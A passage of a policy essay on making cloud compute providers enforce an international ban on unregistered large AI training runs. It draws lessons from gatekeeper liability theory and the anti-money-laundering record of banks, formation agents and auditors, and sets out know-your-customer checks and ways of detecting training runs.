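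Suppose one of the company's 100 customers is a violator, and the company cannot tell which. Its expected fine is $100 million, so it adds $1 million to every bill. Fifty honest customers leave because their projects are not worth the extra money. The violator stays because it expects a large profit from its forbidden model. The company must now spread the same $100 million over the remaining fifty customers, at $2 million each. If 25 more honest customers leave, the surcharge rises to $4 million. By then the fine has driven away most of the honest customers without stopping the violation.

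Hamdani acknowledges that liability also gives the company a reason to investigate its customers, and the problem shrinks as the company gets better at telling them apart. Partnoy similarly argues that a gatekeeper that sees warning signs can charge the risky client more. Charging more would help little under an AI agreement, because the agreement is meant to stop the run and a violator might willingly pay.

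According to Huang, Hamdani favors negligence because strict liability may destabilize the market when gatekeepers cannot reliably separate honest clients from dishonest ones. Under negligence, a careful provider has almost no expected fine to pass on. Huang also finds that providers that already meet a negligence standard gain little by scaring violators off to a competitor, as they would under strict liability. Providers' effort under negligence also stays fairly steady when the authority changes how hard it looks for violators, whereas under strict liability it rises and falls with the risk of being caught.

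### Too many reports

A duty to report seems less harmful than a duty to refuse, since the customer keeps its service. But *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"* (Takáts, 2006) shows how heavy fines can make reports useless. In its model, a bank handles a transaction that may be money laundering. The bank can pay to monitor the transaction, which gives it an imperfect signal, and can then pay to file a report. The government sees only whether the bank filed, and decides how hard to investigate. It fines the bank if it prosecutes laundering that the bank did not report, but never for reporting an innocent customer.

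With very low fines, the bank does not monitor. With moderate fines, it monitors and reports only the suspicious transactions, so the government knows where to look. With higher fines, it reports everything. The government then knows no more than if it had received no reports, so the chance of a successful prosecution falls back to its level without monitoring. Society is worse off than with no fines, because the bank has paid for the monitoring and the paperwork.

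The upper limit of the useful range follows from the bank's choice about a transaction that looks innocent. It reports even that one when the expected fine for staying silent is greater than the cost of a report. The limit is therefore

F = c / (b × i),

where c is the cost of a report, b is the probability that an innocent-looking transaction is in fact laundering, and i is the probability that the government discovers the laundering without a report. Applied to a cloud company, with invented figures, a report might cost $5,000, one innocent-looking customer in 1,000 might be a violator, and the authority might discover half of unreported violations. The limit is then $10 million. With a fine of $100 million, the company would report every customer it has.

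Takáts's remedies follow from the formula. The government can lower the fine, or promise not to fine banks with a good reporting record for some period. It can also charge for each report. A filing fee of $45,000 would raise the cost of a report to $50,000 and the limit to $100 million. Lowering the fine is not always enough. When monitoring is expensive and reporting is cheap, any fine large enough to make the bank monitor also makes it report everything. A fee solves this problem, and the government could return the money to the industry as a whole.

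The model also implies that fines should fall as the harm from a violation grows. A government that fears laundering more will investigate harder, even where no bank has filed a report, and this already puts more pressure on banks. States that regard a forbidden training run as a catastrophe would be tempted to raise fines instead.

Evidence from banking is mixed. Takáts found that US suspicious transaction reports rose steeply along with fines, while prosecutions declined after 1999. But *The impact of anti money laundering oversight on banks' suspicious transaction reporting* (Gara, Manaresi and colleagues, 2019) found that inspections of Italian banks led to more reports, and not just low-quality ones.

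Excessive reporting is probably less of a danger for compute. A customer with 10,000 H100-equivalents would need more than nine months to reach 10^26 operations, and the world's roughly 20 million H100-equivalents could supply at most 2,000 such customers, few enough for an authority to look at them all. A provider could also include the customer's operation count in its report, while a bank in Takáts's model can send only a bare warning. The authority would receive too many reports if the law required providers to report anything suspicious about customers of any size, which it might well do to catch developers that split a run among several accounts.

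### When it pays not to look

A knowledge standard, under which a provider is liable only for what it knew about, avoids most of these problems. The provider has no reason to turn away a customer who merely looks odd or to report every customer, but it has a good reason to avoid finding out what its customers are doing.

Suppose our cloud company thinks a customer is 5% likely to be a violator, and a $50,000 check would show whether it is. If the company checks, it spends the $50,000 and, one time in twenty, has to give up $2 million in revenue, for an average cost of $150,000. If it does not check, it keeps the revenue and owes nothing, because it did not know of any violation. A larger fine would not change this, because the company can avoid it by not checking.

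In *Global-Tech v. SEB*, a 2011 patent case, the US Supreme Court treated willful blindness as equivalent to knowledge. The defendant must have believed that a fact was highly probable and taken deliberate steps to avoid learning it. This test would cover a manager who told engineers to stop sending reports on a suspicious customer, but probably not a company that had never set up any monitoring.

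"Reason to know" goes further, because it covers what a reasonable company would have concluded from the facts it had. In practice, this brings the standard close to negligence. Red-flag rules make the standard more definite by listing facts that oblige a company to ask questions before proceeding. US export rules combine these ideas. They count awareness of a high probability as knowledge, allow officials to infer knowledge from willful avoidance of facts, and warn exporters about signs such as a buyer whose business does not fit the product. The US rule of November 2026 on remote access to chips also has a knowledge test.

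For the cloud company, a red flag might be a customer that says it will only run a finished model but orders thousands of tightly connected chips for four months. If the company ignores the flag, it faces an expected fine of $5 million (5% of $100 million). Investigating costs $150,000 on average, so the company will investigate.

Violators can use a published list to learn what to avoid. Takáts explains that US law deliberately leaves the meaning of a "suspicious" transaction vague for this reason. A company can also avoid seeing red flags by keeping no usage records. Spier and Van Loo would therefore judge a platform by what it was technically and financially able to do, rather than by what it did in the past. For compute, a simpler solution is to require companies to keep these records and punish those that don't.

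### Rewards

In *Beyond Liability*, Cunningham (2007) argues that the threat of liability discourages gatekeepers from developing useful skills. Auditors have long resisted any duty to detect fraud, partly because showing they can detect it would expose them to lawsuits when they fail. He proposes rewarding gatekeepers who do their job well, and cites a proposal to give immunity to lawyers who are the first to report a client's misconduct.

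Rewards can replace part of the fine. If the authority in the example cut the fine to $10 million and paid the company $10 million for each violator it stopped, the company would still act on any customer more than 10% likely to be a violator, as it would with a $20 million fine and no reward. But it would have only half as much liability to pass on to honest customers, and it would gain by looking for violators. The authority should pay only after confirming a violation, since paying for every report would again encourage too many reports. It would also need to watch for companies that let a suspicious run continue so they can build a clearer case.

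### Which standard for which duty

The duty to identify customers suits what Huang calls act-based liability. The provider is liable for failing to carry out a required step, whether or not the customer violates the agreement, just as a bank is liable for failing to verify a new client's identity. The authority only has to prove that the record is missing. Moderate fines are enough for most providers, because the step is cheap and inspectors can easily tell when a provider has skipped it. The same rule should cover usage records, since every other duty depends on them.

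The law should give providers two reporting duties, with a different liability standard for each. A provider can count operations, so it can be held strictly liable for failing to report any customer above a fixed amount of compute. Takáts likewise separates banks' reports of cash transactions over $10,000, which require no judgment, from their reports of suspicious activity. Launderers respond to the $10,000 threshold by splitting their deposits, and developers could split their runs, so providers also need a duty to report suspicious patterns below the compute threshold. For that duty, a "reason to know" standard with red flags, modest fines and perhaps a small filing fee would be safer than strict liability.

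Refusing service does the most damage to honest customers, so it calls for the most caution. Strict liability is reasonable when the provider can look up whether it must refuse, as when a customer who is not on the register openly orders a run above the threshold. When the customer has disguised its work, a negligence standard with a safe harbor is better. The heaviest penalties, including prison for managers, should require knowledge or willful blindness.

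The duties also affect one another. Huang points out that if reports are expensive to prepare and the fines for missing one are severe, a gatekeeper may drop the customers most likely to need reporting. The providers with the best records could then send away the customers whose unusual training runs the state wanted to learn about.

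## The record of banks, auditors and company-formation agents

The calculations so far assume that a firm weighs the fine it risks against the fee it earns. Banks, auditors and company-formation agents have had gatekeeper duties for decades, and their record gives some idea of how far real firms behave this way.

### What a bank has to do

In the United States, banks' duties go back to the Bank Secrecy Act of 1970. When a company opens an account, the bank must establish who the company is and, under later rules, who owns it. The bank then monitors the account with software that flags patterns typical of money laundering, such as a series of cash deposits just under $10,000. If an employee investigates and finds no innocent explanation, the bank files a suspicious activity report with the Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN) and must not tell the customer about it. International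 standards call for a "risk-based approach", meaning closer checks on riskier customers.

US financial firms filed about 4.6 million suspicious activity reports in the 2023 fiscal year. A 2018 survey by the Bank Policy Institute, an industry group, found that 19 banks reviewed about 16 million alerts in 2017 and filed some 640,000 reports. These banks employed 14,000 people in compliance and spent $2.4 billion on it, or about $3,750 per report, though the money also paid for identity checks. At the median bank that kept track, law enforcement followed up on about 4% of reports. This understates their use, since investigators can also search the reports without contacting the bank.

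### Seizures and deterrence

In a well-known 2020 critique, the policy researcher Ronald Pol estimated that the anti-money-laundering system affects less than 0.1% of criminal finances and that compliance costs more than a hundred times what the authorities recover. Europol had earlier estimated that EU countries confiscate about 1% of criminal profits.

Defenders of the system reply that seizures are the wrong measure. If the rules deter a crime by making the proceeds too hard to use, there is nothing to seize. Findley, Nielson and Sharman, in *Global Shell Games*, also consider totals of seized money a poor guide, because they give little idea of how many violations go unnoticed. But neither argument shows that the rules deter much crime. Nobody knows how much criminal money there would be without them, and even the percentages above rest on rough guesses about how much there is now. A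 more useful measure may be how hard it is for criminals to get past a bank's checks.

### How TD Bank failed

In October 2024, TD Bank became the first US bank to plead guilty to conspiring to launder money. According to the IRS's *TD Bank pleads guilty to Bank Secrecy Act and money laundering conspiracy* (2024), senior executives enforced a "flat cost paradigm", which kept the bank's budget from growing even as its profits and risks rose. The bank added no new monitoring scenarios between 2014 and late 2022. From 2018 to April 2024, it left 92% of its transaction volume unmonitored, about $18.3 trillion, including most checks. JD Supra's *TD Bank gets $1.3 Billion Penalty from FinCEN* quotes the settlement's finding that TD knowingly spent an order of magnitude less on anti-money-laundering compliance than its peers.

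Three laundering networks moved more than $670 million through TD Bank between 2019 and 2023. The largest processed over $470 million, mainly by depositing cash in accounts under other people's names. Da Ying Sze, who later pleaded guilty to laundering drug money, often brought the cash into branches in bags. FinCEN found that TD had failed to name him in more than 500 of the reports that banks must file on large cash transactions. The network gave employees gift cards worth about $57,000 so that they would keep processing the deposits, or roughly 12 cents for every $1,000. In the second scheme, a jewelry business moved nearly $120 million through shell accounts before TD reported it. The third network withdrew its money from cash machines in Colombia, using dozens of cards that five TD employees had issued.

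FinCEN had already penalized TD in 2013 for failing to report transactions linked to a Ponzi scheme, and regulators and the bank's own auditors repeatedly raised concerns about its monitoring. But a manager who kept the budget flat in 2014 saved money immediately, while the large penalty came ten years later. It totaled about $3 billion, more than four times what the three networks had moved. White & Case's *Lessons Learned from DOJ's First Money Laundering Plea* adds that the settlement capped the bank's assets and limited its expansion. Ni's *Ex-TD Bank employees sentenced in money-laundering scheme* (2026) reports that two former mid-level employees received prison sentences in July 2026. TD was still repairing its controls that December, according to BNN Bloomberg's *U.S. remediation efforts remain a priority for TD Bank* (2026).

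The case partly supports Pol's critics. The Justice Department said that TD had become the bank of choice for several laundering organizations, which suggests that they found other banks harder to use. If so, the other banks' checks had some effect, but they diverted the launderers to a bank with weaker checks instead of stopping them.

Other large firms have since paid heavily for similar failures. ABC News' *US hits Bank of America with $1.2 billion fine* (2026) reports that the bank admitted willfully violating the Bank Secrecy Act. The same month, American Express, one of Van Loo's examples of an enforcer-firm, was fined $350 million over $13 billion in potentially illicit activity (Law360, *Amex Fined $350M Over Anti-Money Laundering Lapses*). Neither case is good evidence of whether TD's penalty deterred anyone, because at least part of the conduct came before it. A broker-dealer's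 $125 million penalty is more discouraging. The law firm Troutman explains that regulators had identified faults in the broker-dealer's monitoring in 2018, but it failed to fix them, and more than 50,000 foreign wires worth over $10 billion went unmonitored.

### Customers that banks drop

Banks can also reduce their risk by refusing whole classes of customers. In 2013 Barclays told many money-transfer firms, including Dahabshiil, that it would close their accounts. Dahabshiil carried much of the money that Somali migrants sent home. Worldwide, the number of active correspondent banks, which make payments for banks in other countries, fell by about a fifth between 2011 and 2018. An account that earns little does not justify the cost of checking it or the risk of a fine, and the US Treasury concluded in 2023 that low profits were the main reason banks dropped money-transfer firms and foreign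 banks.

Banks may be much more lenient with profitable or well-connected customers. EagleBank, a smaller American bank, let favored clients run a check fraud, partly because its chief executive and chief credit officer repeatedly overruled compliance staff who tried to close the accounts. The conduct lasted from 2008 to 2021, according to Gibson Dunn's *Mid-Year Developments in Anti-Money Laundering in 2026* (2026). In June 2026, the bank agreed to pay about $9.7 million over the conduct.

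Refusing customers has since become risky too. In 2025 President Trump ordered regulators to look for banks that had dropped customers over their politics, religion or lawful business activity, and to take remedial action, including fines. According to Gibson Dunn, prosecutors reportedly subpoenaed several of the largest banks in 2026 about whom they had dropped and why. FinCEN has also proposed a looser standard for compliance programs that would limit many penalties to "significant or systemic" failures and give banks more discretion over where to focus their effort. A bank would then face somewhat less risk from an honest mistake about a customer, and perhaps have less reason to drop a whole class of customers.

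### Shopping for an untraceable company

Banks need to know who owns their corporate customers, and compute providers would too. A shell company has a legal identity but no real business. Most shell companies are lawful, but those that nobody can trace to a beneficial owner, the person who ultimately controls the company, are very useful to criminals. The international standard requires states to make the beneficial owner's identity available to the authorities. In practice, according to Findley and colleagues, only the agents who form and sell companies can reliably collect this information.

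To find out whether agents do, the researchers invented 21 consultants and sent 7,466 emails to 3,773 agents in 182 countries. Each email asked the agent to form a company, stressed confidentiality and asked about identity documents. The researchers assigned versions of the email at random so they could attribute differences in the replies to the wording. In the placebo version, the sender was from a rich country with little corruption, such as Norway or New Zealand. Other versions cited the international rule, mentioned penalties or offered to pay a premium for confidentiality. In the "corruption" version, the sender worked in government procurement in a highly corrupt country. In the "terrorism" version, the sender was a citizen of a country such as Yemen or Lebanon who worked for Muslim charities in Saudi Arabia.

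An agent complied fully if it asked for a certified copy of a photo identity document, and partly if it asked for something weaker. The main international sample gave these results, as percentages of all emails sent:

| Version | Offered a company with no documents | Asked for some documents | Asked for certified documents | Refused | Did not reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Placebo | 8.7 | 16.5 | 18.9 | 11.1 | 44.9 |
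| Cites the rule | 9.0 | 16.4 | 16.9 | 9.2 | 48.6 |
| Mentions penalties | 7.6 | 19.3 | 15.9 | 7.6 | 49.6 |
| Offers a premium | 6.0 | 17.6 | 14.2 | 12.3 | 49.9 |
| Corruption | 8.9 | 14.0 | 15.2 | 8.4 | 53.6 |
| Terrorism | 5.4 | 11.1 | 15.3 | 10.1 | 58.1 |

Across the whole study, 22% of the agents' replies asked for no documents. A buyer would have to make about twelve approaches on average to be offered an untraceable company. Agents who didn't reply were rarely doing so as a polite way to refuse, since 91% of the international agents who had never answered also ignored a harmless follow-up from the researchers.

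Company-formation agents offered anonymous companies to the suspected terrorist less often than to the placebo customer, but they offered them to the obvious corruption risk just as often. Citing the rule made no clear difference, so ignorance of it was probably not why agents failed to comply. Offering a premium significantly reduced requests for certified documents but did not produce more anonymous offers, so the evidence that agents took the bribe is weaker than the drop in document requests alone suggests.

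Mentioning a familiar enforcer, the Internal Revenue Service, worked better, cutting offers of anonymous incorporation from 11.1% to 7.6% in a separate American sample. Offers fell because more agents failed to reply, rather than because they began checking identities.

Surprisingly, agents in rich countries were the least likely to follow the rule. A buyer needed to approach about 25 agents in tax havens and 12 in developing countries to find one who would break it, but fewer than 8 in rich countries. In the American sample, 41.5% of the agents who replied asked for no documents, and only ten of 1,722 met the full international standard. Allred, Findley and colleagues also found that firms in rich countries complied less than those in tax havens or developing countries, and that tax-haven firms responded to appeals to international law.

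Cost is unlikely to be the main obstacle, since poorer countries did better than rich ones. Supervision seems to matter more. Several countries that regulated their company-formation agents had nearly perfect records, while the United States did not license them. This fits the Italian evidence that bank inspections led to more suspicious transaction reports without a large increase in low-quality ones.

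### Ten years of tighter rules

The researchers repeated the test in 2020 and 2021, after governments had tightened the rules on beneficial ownership. *Does Changing the Rules Change Behaviour?* (Findley, Gullo and colleagues, 2022) reports that anonymous offers rose from 8.7% to 10% of approaches and full compliance fell from 9.7% to 5.6%. The two rounds used different lists of agents, so the decline may not be real, but there is little sign of improvement. The paper also compared the first-round results with a database of countries' laws. Stricter laws were associated with better compliance but accounted for only about a sixth of the variation.

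Many governments had spent those years building public registers of owners. The registers relied on people to tell the truth, and the British one came to include false entries such as a Mr Jesus Christ, resident in Heaven. In 2021 the United States enacted a law requiring many companies to report their owners to FinCEN, but since March 2025 the duty has applied only to foreign companies registered to do business there.

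The bank version of the experiment is harder to reconcile with the economic theory. For *Banking bad?* (2024), Findley, Nielson and Sharman set up real shell companies and used them to ask internationally connected banks around the world for accounts. Some companies suggested corruption, terrorist financing or tax evasion, and others looked harmless. The banks barely distinguished between them, or between customers offering to bring more or less money, though a profit-seeking bank ought to care about the amount. *Banking bad?* suggests that banks mostly follow routines.

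If compute providers behave the same way, the exact size of a penalty may matter less than a well-written routine. That favors the duty to report every customer above a fixed amount of compute over the vaguer duty to report suspicious patterns, which might change providers' behavior very little.

### Auditors and compliance advisers

Banks and formation agents usually lose little by refusing one customer, but auditors can have much more at stake. Arthur Andersen, one of the five largest accounting firms, audited the energy company Enron while also selling it other services. In 2000 Enron paid Andersen $25 million for the audit and $27 million for the other work. In February 2001, Andersen partners discussed whether to keep Enron as a client, given their worries about partnerships that held debt off its books. They noted that the fees could reach $100 million a year, and decided to keep the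 client. One of Andersen's accounting experts had objected to Enron's methods. Enron complained about him, and Andersen removed him from Enron matters.

Staff at Arthur Andersen, Enron's auditor, shredded Enron documents in the autumn of 2001, shortly before Enron went bankrupt that December. A jury convicted the firm of obstructing justice in 2002. Clients left, and within months it stopped auditing public companies. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, too late to save the firm.

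Congress responded with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which bars auditors from selling many consulting services to the companies they audit and requires the lead partner to change every five years. A committee of independent directors, instead of the managers, now hires the auditor, and a new public board inspects audit firms. Congress did not adopt the strict liability that Coffee and Partnoy wanted, and companies still pay for their own audits.

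Andersen's collapse also left only four large audit firms. When prosecutors pursued one of them, KPMG, in 2005 for selling abusive tax shelters, they settled for $456 million and postponed the criminal case. Many observers thought the government feared being left with only three.

Outside compliance advisers, the law and accounting firms that design companies' monitoring programs and investigate failures, face even less risk of liability. In *Compliance Gatekeepers*, Asaf Eckstein and Roy Shapira explain that plaintiffs must generally show that an adviser acted in bad faith, which requires internal company documents. Managers have these documents but also have a reason not to sue, since a lawsuit might expose their own conduct. Shareholders have a reason to sue but cannot get the documents. Another legal doctrine can bar the company from suing on the ground that it shares the blame.

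Prosecutors often treat a company more leniently because it hired outside experts, so managers can effectively buy an excuse. Eckstein and Shapira would give companies this credit only if the experts face a real threat of liability or at least have to disclose their work. The same condition would make sense for a cloud company that hires a consultant to certify its customer checks. Otherwise the certificate could protect the company in court even if no one had examined the checks carefully.

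### Apple and Facebook as enforcers

Technology companies have some experience policing their own customers. Bendix and MacKay's *Fox in the Henhouse* traces how Apple and Facebook responded between 2010 and 2020 when the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) told them to control app developers.

Some free games in Apple's app store got children to spend their parents' money. Entering a password opened a 15-minute window for further purchases, and one child spent $2,600 in a pet-hotel game. Apple took 30% of developers' sales and at first did little, even after the FTC told app stores in a report to do more. Parents saw the charges on their bills and complained, the press took up the story, and some parents sued. Apple settled with them in 2013, explained the charges more clearly and added warnings. In 2014 it agreed to pay customers $32.5 million and accepted a 20-year order. Bendix and MacKay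 find that it policed the problem carefully from then on.

Facebook was under a similar order to verify how developers protected users' data, but it still let selected developers collect data about users' friends. Most of those friends did not know, and they received no bill that could have alerted them. The consulting firm Cambridge Analytica paid 270,000 people to take a personality test and collected data on about 87 million of their friends. Facebook knew about this but cut the firm off only after major newspapers published insiders' accounts in 2018. The next year, the FTC fined Facebook $5 billion and ordered annual independent audits.

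Bendix and MacKay conclude that these companies police their partners reliably only when victims can see the harm and report it. They have only two cases, so they cannot rule out other explanations. Sharing data was close to the center of Facebook's business, while Apple could give up misleading children's games at little cost. A forbidden training run resembles the Facebook case in both respects, because it has no obvious victim who would complain while it is going on, and the customer may be one of the provider's largest.

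### How compute differs from money

Monitoring should work much better for compute than it has for money. A criminal payment looks much like any other. The $670 million laundered through TD Bank was about 0.004% of the value of the transactions the bank left unmonitored, and a launderer can spread such a sum over many banks. In contrast, 10,000 chips are bulky and expensive, and few customers rent that many.

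Identity checks have no such advantage, because a developer can hide behind the same shell companies as a launderer. At the rate found in the second experiment, a developer would need to send about 100 emails to get ten untraceable companies and divide a run among ten accounts. A provider that asks only for a certificate of incorporation would learn almost nothing about who controls the customer.

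The authority would also need a substitute for the complaints that kept Apple careful. It could copy the shell-company experiment by trying to rent chips under invented names, which would show how often providers check. It could also pay insiders to report violations. Gibson Dunn describes a FinCEN proposal from April 2026 to give whistleblowers up to 30% of the money collected when penalties exceed $1 million. Compliance staff could qualify after a 120-day wait. A similar reward might appeal to a cloud engineer who noticed a strange four-month computing job.

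Compute has fewer providers than banking, so a violator has fewer chances to find a willing one. In the international sample, 8.4% of approaches produced an anonymous offer. If each compute provider had the same chance of accepting an anonymous violator, independently of the others, a violator who could try fifty providers would find a willing one 99% of the time. With only five, it would succeed about 36% of the time. The growth of small AI clouds is therefore a problem even if each is no more careless than a hyperscaler.

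Gatekeepers are hard to punish when there are only a few of them, as prosecutors found after Andersen. A state that relies on three hyperscalers for much of its computing can hardly threaten to close one, and closing one would hurt thousands of innocent customers. The asset cap on TD may be a better model. An authority could forbid a careless provider to add chips or accept new large customers until it had fixed its checks. This would cost a fast-growing company a great deal without disrupting its existing customers.

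## Know-your-customer duties for computing power

The law has to set out which checks a provider must make before an authority can punish it for careless ones. Banks' know-your-customer (KYC) duties require them to establish who a customer is, who owns it and what it will use the service for, and to keep records. In 2023 Microsoft called for similar duties on companies that rent out compute for the most powerful AI models. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) turned the idea into a procedure that the US government could adopt. A year later Heim and colleagues included it in their wider plan, in which a compute provider acts as securer, record keeper, verifier and sometimes enforcer.

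### One customer, from application to shutdown

Suppose the forty-person company asks an American cloud company for 10,000 chips for 126 days, and the United States has joined the ban on unregistered runs above 10^26 operations. Customers who want thousands of chips usually have to negotiate with a sales team, as Egan and Heim point out, so the cloud company has time to make its checks before the work starts.

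A cloud company first has to establish who the customer is. Egan and Heim's list, adapted from banking, starts with proof of incorporation, the registered office, a tax number and the names of directors, board members and senior managers. The cloud company then identifies the beneficial owners. Under the American definition, these are the people who hold at least 25% of a company or exercise substantial control over it. The cloud company records each owner's name and any aliases, date and place of birth, nationality, home address and the number of an official identity document, and checks what it can against government registers. If five founders each owned 20%, none would reach the ownership threshold, and the cloud company would have to judge which of them had substantial control.

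Honest companies should find this easy, since they have already given most of the same documents to their banks. A violator may hide behind a chain of shell companies, and the record of formation agents suggests it could buy them easily. Heim and colleagues therefore propose applying the banks' "enhanced due diligence" to risky customers, which can include commissioning an intelligence report on the owners. A $200,000 investigation would be excessive for a customer renting one server, but it would add only about 0.13% to the forty-person company's $150 million bill.

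Egan and Heim also want providers to report customers who match a "high-risk" profile. Their suggested warning signs include being on a US sanctions or export-control list, having money from an unclear source, and ordering much more compute than leading models normally need. They wrote the list with American export policy in mind, so many of the signs concern ties to particular countries. An AI agreement would need its own list, perhaps starting with people who previously ran a company that broke the agreement.

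Next, the cloud company asks what the chips are for. The customer says it will run an existing model for paying users. The cloud company cannot easily verify this, but it can compare the answer with the order. A company serving users can spread the work over many small groups of chips, so if the customer insists on one block of 10,000, the sales team should ask why.

The order is also large enough that the customer could reach the threshold by using all the chips for one training run. Heim and colleagues suggest that a provider could withhold compute for such a run until the developer proves it has notified the government. Our customer doesn't need to provide that proof, because it says it won't train a model. The cloud company accepts the order, records the stated purpose and starts monitoring.

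For customers whose needs are uncertain, Egan and Heim propose warnings when usage reaches 50% and 80% of the threshold. In this case the warnings would come on about day 63 and day 101, leaving 25 days to act after the second. On the 700,000 H100-equivalents at New Carlisle, the 80% warning would leave about 20 hours. Warnings are therefore little use on the largest sites, where the provider has to determine before the run begins whether the customer will reach the threshold.

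The cloud company may not have to wait for a warning. By the third week it notices the chips running at nearly full load day and night while very little data leaves the building, unlike in a service with paying users. Heim and colleagues would have the provider ask the customer for an explanation, as a bank does with a strange payment, and refer serious cases to the regulator. But asking would also alert the customer, which could copy its half-trained model to another provider and continue there. It would be safer to pause the job first, or at least to watch for a large outbound transfer, since providers already measure outbound data.

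Besides ending the customer's access, the cloud provider can take milder steps, such as stopping one job or reducing the number of chips. Heim and colleagues want to keep verification separate from enforcement. An authority may order a shutdown based on intelligence the provider never had, and it may impose a fine instead of a shutdown for a violation the provider found.

The cloud company keeps records of the customer's identity papers, stated purpose and usage, and of its own decisions. If the model later causes harm, investigators can use these records to trace the model to the people who trained it. Egan and Heim would also have providers record refusals. Those records could be particularly useful under an AI agreement, because a customer whom one provider has refused is likely to try another.

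As securers, cloud providers must also protect customers who follow the rules. A thief who copies a registered model gets the result of a 10^26-operation training run without doing the run, so counting operations will not reveal the theft. Heim and colleagues judge that a careful customer of a careful provider is safe from most opportunistic thieves, but almost certainly not from state hackers. They want regulators to set higher security standards for any provider that can host frontier training.

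### What a provider can see without reading customer data

Everything the cloud company in the example noticed came from billing and running its own building. Heim and colleagues interviewed six commercial providers and read the privacy policies of several large and small ones to find out what data they collect.

| Evidence | What it helps to establish | Do providers collect it? | Can the customer disguise it? |
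|---|---|---|---|
| Names, addresses, payment details, internet addresses | Who the customer is | Yes | Yes, with false details |
| Chips reserved and hours used | The most operations the customer could have performed | Yes, for billing | Hardly at all |
| Power use, and network traffic between machines | Whether the chips are working on one job, and how hard | Yes, for maintenance | Partly, probably by slowing the job |
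| Activity of the chips and memory inside each machine | The type of job, and a closer count of operations | Some do | Partly, probably by slowing the job |
| Code, training data and settings | What the model is learning | No | Providers do not normally look |

Billing records are the hardest evidence to falsify, but they show only an upper limit on how much computing a customer did. To tell training from other work, a provider needs the technical measurements. Heim and colleagues expected a frontier training run in 2024 to involve tens of thousands of chips working at a fairly constant rate, with regular patterns of traffic between them and little contact with the internet. When a company runs a model for users, the load usually rises and falls with demand, and the model's answers go out over the internet all day.

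One proposed method starts from the small number of hardware arrangements on which a customer could train a frontier model. The provider runs known jobs on each arrangement, or collects measurements from jobs whose purpose it knows, and uses the data to build a program that recognizes training. When a new customer rents one of these arrangements, the provider compares the program's classification with what the customer declared, and a person investigates if the two disagree.

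Early tests of such programs went well. One set of classifiers used measurements from a collection of more than 3,000 jobs at MIT and told ten kinds of AI model apart with 95% accuracy. Others were about as accurate at classifying scientific computing jobs using only their power use. But the researchers ran most of the jobs themselves, on a few types of hardware, and identifying a model's design is a different task from catching a developer who is trying to hide a training run.

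Even 95% accuracy would produce many false alarms. Suppose a provider has 1,000 large jobs, of which ten are undeclared training runs, and its detection program is right 95% of the time about both kinds. It would catch nine or ten of the undeclared runs and wrongly flag about 50 of the 990 lawful jobs, so roughly five flags in six would be mistakes. That error rate is acceptable if a flag prompts a phone call, but not if it automatically shuts down the job.

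Since 2024, developers have also begun to put much more compute into reinforcement learning, in which a model produces many answers and learns from those that score well. Producing answers is the same kind of work as running a finished model, so a program that learned to recognize older training runs might mistake some of this work for ordinary use. An operation count avoids this problem because it covers all of a customer's computing, but it also flags lawful companies that only run models for a very large number of users.

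To count operations, a provider that knows only how many chips a customer rented has to guess how efficiently the customer used them. If the provider assumes 40% efficiency, it will calculate that the forty-person company reaches the threshold on day 126. If the company actually achieves 50%, it does so on day 101, when the provider's estimate is still below 81% of the threshold. Counters inside the chips can give a better figure, and power use can too, though more roughly. The law must also define an operation. An H100 can perform about twice as many operations at 8-bit precision as at the 16-bit precision assumed in these figures, so a developer that trained at 8 bits could reach the threshold in about half the time.

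Confidential computing might eventually show what these measurements cannot, such as whether a developer ran a required safety test. Some recent chips, including the H100, have a protected area whose contents even the cloud company cannot read. The chip can issue a signed statement about the program that ran there, and the customer can pass it to a regulator without revealing anything else. When Heim and colleagues wrote, nobody had fully tested this method on real training runs. Customers can also use the protected area just to hide their work from the provider, but they cannot hide how many chips they rent.

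### The threshold and why it ages

At 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second per H100, a run of 10^26 operations takes about 2.9 million chip-days, which a developer can divide between chips and time in many ways:

| H100s | Days to reach 10^26 operations |
|---|---|
| 10,000 | 289 |
| 30,000 | 96 |
| 100,000 | 29 |
| 700,000 | 4 |

Heim and colleagues give a higher figure, around 60,000 H100s for 90 days at 34% efficiency. At that duration and efficiency, about 38,000 chips seem to be enough, if each has a theoretical peak of 10^15 operations a second. A provider that used the higher figure to decide which customers to watch would miss some who could reach the threshold within three months.

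The total compute a provider records for a customer will also be larger than the compute used in the final training run. Developers try out designs and repeat failed attempts, and Egan and Heim estimate that the whole process may use two to four times as much compute as the final run. A customer who has used 10^26 operations may therefore have trained a model with only 2.5 × 10^25 to 5 × 10^25. If the ban applies to single runs, as in our example, the provider can use the account total to decide when to start asking questions, but the total does not prove a violation.

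Egan and Heim proposed setting the initial threshold at about the amount of compute OpenAI had used for GPT-4, which by one estimate cost $50 million to train. At the time, this would have covered only a handful of models. They expected the number to grow quickly, because the compute in the largest training runs was doubling every six to twelve months. Falling prices would also add to it. If the price of an operation halves every two years, the forty-person company's $150 million run will cost less than $40 million in four years, and many more companies will be able to afford it. A threshold that once covered a few leading developers will then cover many ordinary ones, and the cost of checking them will rise.

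Better training methods cause the opposite problem. Suppose that each year developers need only a third as much compute to reach a given level of ability. After three years, a model that once took 10^26 operations takes about 3.7 × 10^24, and a customer with 1,000 H100s can train it in 107 days. That customer would never come near the 50% warning. If the states chose 10^26 because they feared what such a model could do, they would have to lower the threshold by a factor of 27 to keep covering models of that ability, and by then the lower threshold would include much harmless work.

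Egan and Heim propose that the government regularly review the threshold with the industry. They would let it rise as well as fall, since society may learn to cope with models that once seemed dangerous. Changing the threshold is harder in a treaty than in a national rule, because amending a treaty can take years. The states could put the threshold in a technical annex with a faster amendment procedure, as the Chemical Weapons Convention does for its lists of chemicals.

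### Attempts to put the duties into law

The first American attempt to make cloud companies verify their foreign customers was unrelated to AI training. In January 2021, near the end of his first term, President Trump signed Executive Order 13984, which told the Commerce Department to write rules requiring these checks. *Know-Your-Customer Is Coming for the Cloud* (Allison and Triolo, 2024) explains that the order followed the SolarWinds hack, in which attackers linked to Russia broke into government networks partly through cloud services. The effort stalled early in the Biden administration after the industry objected. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 revived it in October 2023 and added a duty to report foreign customers who train large AI models.

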